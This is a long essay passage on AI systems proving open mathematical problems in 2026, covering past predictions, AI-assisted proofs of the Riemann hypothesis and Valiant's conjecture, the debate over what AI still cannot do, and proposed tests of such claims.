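Gowers came closest to describing what happened. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes him as saying that computers would "still do the boring bits" during the golden age he predicted, and that it was "unlikely to last for long". A pseudonymous blogger, owl-sowa (2013), in *about timothy gowers*, attributed Gowers's belief in computer mathematics to a "left-brained" style of thinking and saw no sign that he understood how other mathematicians work.

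Gowers's own way of working may well have made the idea easier for him to accept. But he also gave a reason for it: much research applies known methods to new problems. Results such as the unit distance proof have supported this. His view does not seem to have been wishful thinking, since he found it "not particularly pleasant" when GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved a problem that he had spent considerable time on, and he worries that AI could destroy mathematical culture.

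Turing suspected that the opposite kind of wishful thinking was common among intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly than other people do and so are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. This could explain some of the resistance to machine proof, although it would apply to Gowers as much as to Connes.

Optimism alone did not make people accurate. Simon was at least as optimistic as Gowers but misjudged the date by decades. Nine volunteers rated the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 as true or weakly true 42 percent of the time, a fairly good result. The count was 102 of 108 correct in reviews that Kurzweil commissioned. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which extended existing trends in computing power, deserves more trust than his personal judgment.

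Tao's record is harder to explain by temperament, because he was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In 2023 he predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026, a prediction The Decoder judges accurate. A year later he was too pessimistic about FrontierMath. In December 2025 he said in an interview for Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that he expected AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years and settle some high-profile ones. OpenAI's release of October 2026 largely confirmed this.

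Tao's better forecasts were that people would use AI as a collaborator and on many problems at once, and he had used the models for research himself. But his FrontierMath prediction depended on a guess that models would need training data similar to the problems. Gowers also had a good reason to expect computers to transform mathematics, but he could not infer from it when they would, and he allowed them most of a century.

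## What do experts now say AI cannot do in mathematics, and how can those claims be tested?

By the summer of 2026, few mathematicians still doubted that AI could prove new theorems. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he was reporting that the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the notes for a public lecture at the July 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, reports that as recently as early May the lecturer had prepared several slides just to convince mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful.

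People who still see limits mostly point to other parts of a mathematician's work. They say AI does not build new theories, explain its results or choose good questions, and that it lacks taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Some think this will never change. One writer says some of his colleagues believe AI "can never become that creative", although he writes that the October results shocked even the most adamant sceptics.

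### New theories and new definitions

The clearest recent statement of a limit is in Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author. The essay divides AI's results up to then into counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, and applications of known techniques that specialists had not thought of using, as in the unit distance problem. It calls both creative, but says that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem.

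A framework of this kind can make a hard question easy. For example, to find where a line crosses a circle, we can write both as equations in René Descartes's coordinates, such as x² + y² = 25 for the circle and y = x + 1 for the line. Substituting one equation into the other gives x² + x − 12 = 0, so x is 3 or −4, and they cross at (3, 4) and (−4, −3). The calculation takes no geometric insight, because that was needed earlier, to invent coordinates.

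In his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis distinguishes concept-building from problem-solving. He argues that in the past people could rarely solve a famous problem without inventing a new concept, so mathematicians could reward the solution and trust that the concept came with it. AI breaks that link if it can solve the problem without the concept. He thinks AI may dominate problem-solving long before it is any good at concept-building.

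Bessis's career shows how hard it is to say what counts as a new concept. One of his definitions felt to him like a stroke of genius, and it helped him settle a well-known conjecture. Soon afterwards, while working the idea out in full, he discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant field, algebraic K-theory. He thinks a good language model might have noticed the resemblance early on. He uses the term "the Overhang" for the results that someone could get just by connecting existing ideas, and he expects it to be gigantic.

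If a language model had found the same definition through K-theory, a sceptic would probably have said it was only recombining known ideas, but the definition would have been just as useful. A fair test must therefore be based on what mathematicians can later do with a concept, because its origin doesn't determine whether it is new.

### Does the Riemann proof contain new ideas?

In March 2026 Terence Tao expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude and Alpöge's proof is therefore the best available test of the August essay. First impressions were inconclusive. Jonathan Keating told The Economist (reprinted in Hindustan Times) that the proof seems to use "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which had relied on many familiar ideas. James Maynard thought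 it too early to say how much was deep theory-building and how much was existing technique.

In his announcement, which thezvi reproduces, Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

In outline, Stepanov's method proves an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have. It does this by building a second polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. The polynomial (x − 3)¹⁰, for example, is zero ten times at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times at every solution of the equation, the equation can have at most 100 solutions. For a given degree, more repetitions at each solution give a lower limit.

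Differentiating a function reveals its repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Divisibility can play a similar role. A positive whole number below a trillion is divisible by at most eleven different primes, because the product of the first twelve is about 7.4 trillion. If the number must also be divisible by the cube of each prime that divides it, the limit falls to five, because the cube of 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 is about 27 trillion.

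The Riemann proof seems to use the same conflict on a much larger scale. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes Michael Rubinstein's 15-step explanation of the basic argument. A central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. The construction links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. According to Alpöge, each theta lift in the chain imitates one repetition of a zero, and Claude proposed a chain of length √X for studying the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

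On these accounts, the proof looks more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics, which was one of the two possibilities Tao had allowed. It extends an established method to a setting where mathematicians had not known how to use it. Alpöge also says that he and Claude started from a simpler "toy" problem with two quite different ideas, one of them already new and shocking, and that he then guided Claude to the right setting. The August claim about new frameworks has therefore held up so far, although nobody has yet published a complete account of the proof for human readers.

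Another possible counterexample is about a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. A table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, with minus signs in the determinant. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody has found one for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists. OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of his conjecture on 23 November.

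Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) observes that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. It concludes that AI now appears to be creating general mathematical tools. A single framework that settles several old problems would be much better evidence that AI can build theories than any one proof. But mathematicians were applying the geometry of tensors to such questions long before AI, so someone needs to establish which parts of the framework are new.

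### Can anyone read the proofs yet?

Soon after the Riemann announcement, mathematicians complained that the proof explained too little. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called what Alpöge had released "garbled". Both descriptions were fair, since the release was 17 million lines of code. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions.

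Alpöge had expected the proof to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and the code shrank within five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and another of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be easier to read. Because that version is about four times as long, line count is a poor measure of how well people can understand a proof.

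Mathematicians are also translating the code into ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two other accounts, one of them by Bartosz Naskręcki, run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and as of about 1 December no independent reader had fully reviewed either. By then at least some Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

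Mathematicians have had more time to study the results from October, which suggest that long AI proofs may often contain short arguments. Within weeks, Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis into half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. His complaint about the full proof may therefore be temporary.

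The same thing happened with Landau–Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros of L-functions, very close to 1, that would disturb the expected behaviour of the primes. Granville and others had spent decades trying to show that they do not exist, and one of OpenAI's October papers proved it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians then began competing to find the simplest version of the proof. Ben Green of Oxford obtained one that Tao found "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, wanted to use more elementary methods, which also shortened the proof to three pages.

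AI did much of this explaining. Green worked out his version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who produced another version, generally doesn't read papers written by AI. He asks a model for the main new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. So models can help explain a proof when a mathematician knows what to ask, even if the papers they write are hard to follow.

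Like the First Proof referees, Tao complains that those papers dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the hard ones. He also says that a proof can be "too slickly written". When people write proofs, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled, and so where to slow down. A model that makes every step look equally easy removes those signs. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and struggling through such papers helped him understand how Bourgain thought.

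Better training may fix this. In his lecture, Tao assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, in which case its writing should improve considerably too. He considers a later stage, which he calls canonicalization, the most valuable and the least open to optimization by AI. In this stage, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof and work it into textbooks. Bessis wrote in April that the best models could do almost none of this. His example was a 200,000-line Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which the company Math Inc had produced with AI. The proof was a great technical success, but it lacked the general, reusable definitions that others would need to build on it.

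In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could decide any mathematical problem a person typed in. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that a bare verdict would leave out most of what mathematicians want, because proofs also carry methods, constructions and links to other problems. Claude's proof has already given mathematicians more than a verdict. On 29 November the company Axiom announced that it had extended the proof's method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. That result depends on three assumptions taken from published theorems, and somebody still has to confirm that the Lean code states them correctly.

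Other objections concern what mathematics is for. Peter Scholze, endorsing a June declaration on AI by a group of mathematicians, wrote that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics", as *End of Civilization News* reports. No theorem that AI proves could refute this, because it isn't a claim about what AI can do. Someone can agree with Scholze and still expect AI to become better than people at every step towards that goal. Tao warns that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI's abilities is true with whether they want it to be true.

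### Choosing questions

People supplied the questions for the best-known results of 2026, including the problems that OpenAI's model tried for the October release. According to Zvi, the prompt included an instruction to resolve a problem even if it was "open".

People also chose many of the directions. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* also says that Alpöge contributed taste, intuition and expertise. But Alpöge himself says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

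This is weak evidence that AI cannot choose good questions, because companies have had little reason to work on that ability. Solving a famous problem impresses investors and newspapers immediately, whereas it may take twenty years to recognize that a new question was a good one. Tao makes a related point using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Mathematicians could once judge progress by solved problems because solving them also tended to train students and lead to new techniques and better questions. If AI companies aim only at solutions, they may solve problems without producing these other benefits.

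Defector raises the concern that good conjectures could run out. In the past, mathematicians came up with new ones while struggling with old ones, and the struggle also formed their taste. If AI settles conjectures faster than people can replace them, the ability to think of good questions will become scarcer and more valuable. The pace is already making it hard to plan. According to Quanta Magazine, a report by 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard suggests that departments may consider accepting research statements that don't mention future plans.

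Evidence about models' judgement of their own work is mixed. Bessis recounts that after the first round of First Proof in February, OpenAI did not know which of its solutions were correct and needed outside mathematicians to help it find out. Daniel Litt was puzzled that models were not constantly proving amazing theorems, since a person with the same broad abilities almost certainly would be. The autumn results have largely removed that puzzle. A model can also use Lean to check whether a formal proof is correct, but Lean cannot assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

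A simple experiment could test how well AI chooses questions. Organizers could ask mathematicians and AI systems to propose about fifty questions each in the same field. Experts would rate the questions without knowing which came from AI, and the organizers would publish the list and count how many from each group had led to further work after five years. The count would take longer than the ratings but be less subjective and more convincing, though mathematicians might just work on whichever questions the experts had praised.

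For a cheaper version of this test, researchers could train a model only on mathematics written before 1960, give it a mix of conjectures from that time and ask which would prove most fruitful. They could then compare its answers with which ones did, and with the opinions of mathematicians of the period. This would test the ability to recognize good questions but not to invent them.

### Does the sceptics' record count against them?

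The fact that past sceptics were wrong does not prove that present ones are. In August The Decoder quoted a researcher named Saha who expects some academics to remain sceptical "until the very end", like John Henry, who in American folklore worked himself to death competing against a steam drill.

Michael Harris, a number theorist, criticized a version of this argument in Boston Review in June. In that version, people said AI could never solve Go, but the program AlphaZero did, and since mathematics is also a game, AI will solve it too. Harris doubts that mathematics is a game, but his main objection is that the conclusion would not follow even if it were. Success at one game does not imply success at every other, just as a program that wins at draughts would not necessarily win at football.

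Harris is right that the argument fails logically. But a defender could reply that it was only ever an argument from similar cases, like most reasoning about the future. Its strength depends on whether the cases are alike in the ways that matter. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules always determine who has won. Lean similarly checks whether a mathematical proof is correct, and AlphaProof learned from practice in much the same way.

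The comparison with Go was therefore good for proving theorems that somebody has already stated. Five months after Harris's essay, Claude helped to prove the hypothesis that many mathematicians had named as the point of no return. The comparison is much weaker for other parts of mathematics. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has said that AI will get much better at mathematics than people, perhaps within ten years, because mathematics is a closed system with rules, like Go and chess. Bessis objects that this argument leaves out the invention of concepts. Mathematics has no rule for choosing a winner when two mathematicians propose different definitions.

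Developers might find a substitute, such as rewarding a model for definitions that shorten many proofs at once. Coordinates would score very well on this test. But a model could also shorten proofs in ways that make them harder to read, as the two versions of the Riemann code show. Goodhart's law would then apply. Good concept-building may also emerge without any special reward. The August essay points out that nobody explicitly designed the mathematical abilities that models already have.

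The list of failed predictions also makes sceptics look worse than they are, since no event can confirm that computers will never do something. The list is a better guide to new claims that closely resemble the old ones. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would prove a given famous theorem, and they did so again this autumn. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. About a month before Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao speculated that one might come in 2050. These misses give reason to doubt a prediction that the Hodge conjecture will remain unsolved until 2050, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will soon invent a theory as useful as coordinates.

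Several people who describe today's limits do not expect them to last. Bessis writes that "there is nothing magical about the human brain" and that machines will probably at some point surpass people in every aspect of mathematical creativity. Schneier and his co-author are confident that AI will eventually develop the creativity they say it lacks. They do not know whether this will take months, years or decades, but guess "sooner rather than later".

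### Four questions to ask about a claimed limit

The successes and failures since the 1950s suggest some questions to ask when an expert says that AI cannot do something in mathematics:

1. Is the claim about what is possible in principle, what current methods can do, or whether people will understand the result?
2. What does the claim assume about computers or mathematics, and has that assumption failed before?
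3. What result would show that the claim is wrong?
4. By what date should we expect that result if the claim is wrong?

The August essay's claim that AI is weak at building "deep and sustained new theory" holds up well against these questions. The claim is about practice, since it describes current systems and the essay predicts that it will stop being true. It assumes that recombining ideas and building a theory are different abilities, so success at one is little evidence of the other. Similar assumptions have failed before. In 2024, Tao expected models to struggle without training data close to the problem. But the essay appeared after models had overcome that difficulty, and it names something they had still not done.

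*From Solvers to Research* describes Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", which comes close to specifying a result that would refute a claim about what AI cannot do in mathematics. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the product of x and the 24th powers of 1 − x, 1 − x², 1 − x³ and so on, which begins x − 24x² + 252x³. Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime p, the number in front of xᵖ lies between −2p^5.5 and 2p^5.5. For p = 2, the number is −24 and the limits are about −90.5 and 90.5.

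Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974, using a large body of new geometry that Alexander Grothendieck and others had developed over the preceding decades. A machine that started from the elementary statement and invented something comparable would clearly have built a theory. But this would not be a fair test of any current language model, because the training data would include Deligne's proof and thousands of papers based on it. Developers would have to train a system without them. The machine might also find an elementary proof, which would be a wonderful result but would not show that it could build theories. A failure would prove little, since human mathematicians took 58 years.

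A more practical test would be whether other people use the definition. The August claim would be wrong if an AI system introduced a definition with no close equivalent in the literature and mathematicians then used it to solve several problems that the system's developers had not had in mind. Independent specialists would have to search for earlier versions, since Bessis thought of his definition without knowing that K-theory already had an equivalent. The essay sets no deadline, but the end of 2028 would be reasonable because it would give people two years to digest the proofs of autumn 2026, which may already contain such a definition. If none had appeared by then, the claim would have lasted longer than most recent claims about what language models cannot do.

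The belief of He's colleagues that AI "can never become that creative" is much harder to test. The word "never" makes it a claim about what is possible in principle. It seems to assume that creativity depends on something no program could have. Dreyfus assumed the same about intuition, and programs have since done much of what he thought required it. It is also unclear how creative "that creative" is. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain left Alpöge in awe, but a sceptic could reply that it only combined theta lifts with Stepanov's old method. A sceptic could say the same kind of thing about any future result, because every proof builds on earlier work. And since the claim has no deadline, no number of years without a creative machine could confirm it.

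He's colleagues could turn it into a claim that others can test. They could name ten human discoveries they consider creative enough and say what those have in common. They could then agree to judge new results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them, and say how many machine results would have to pass before they changed their minds.
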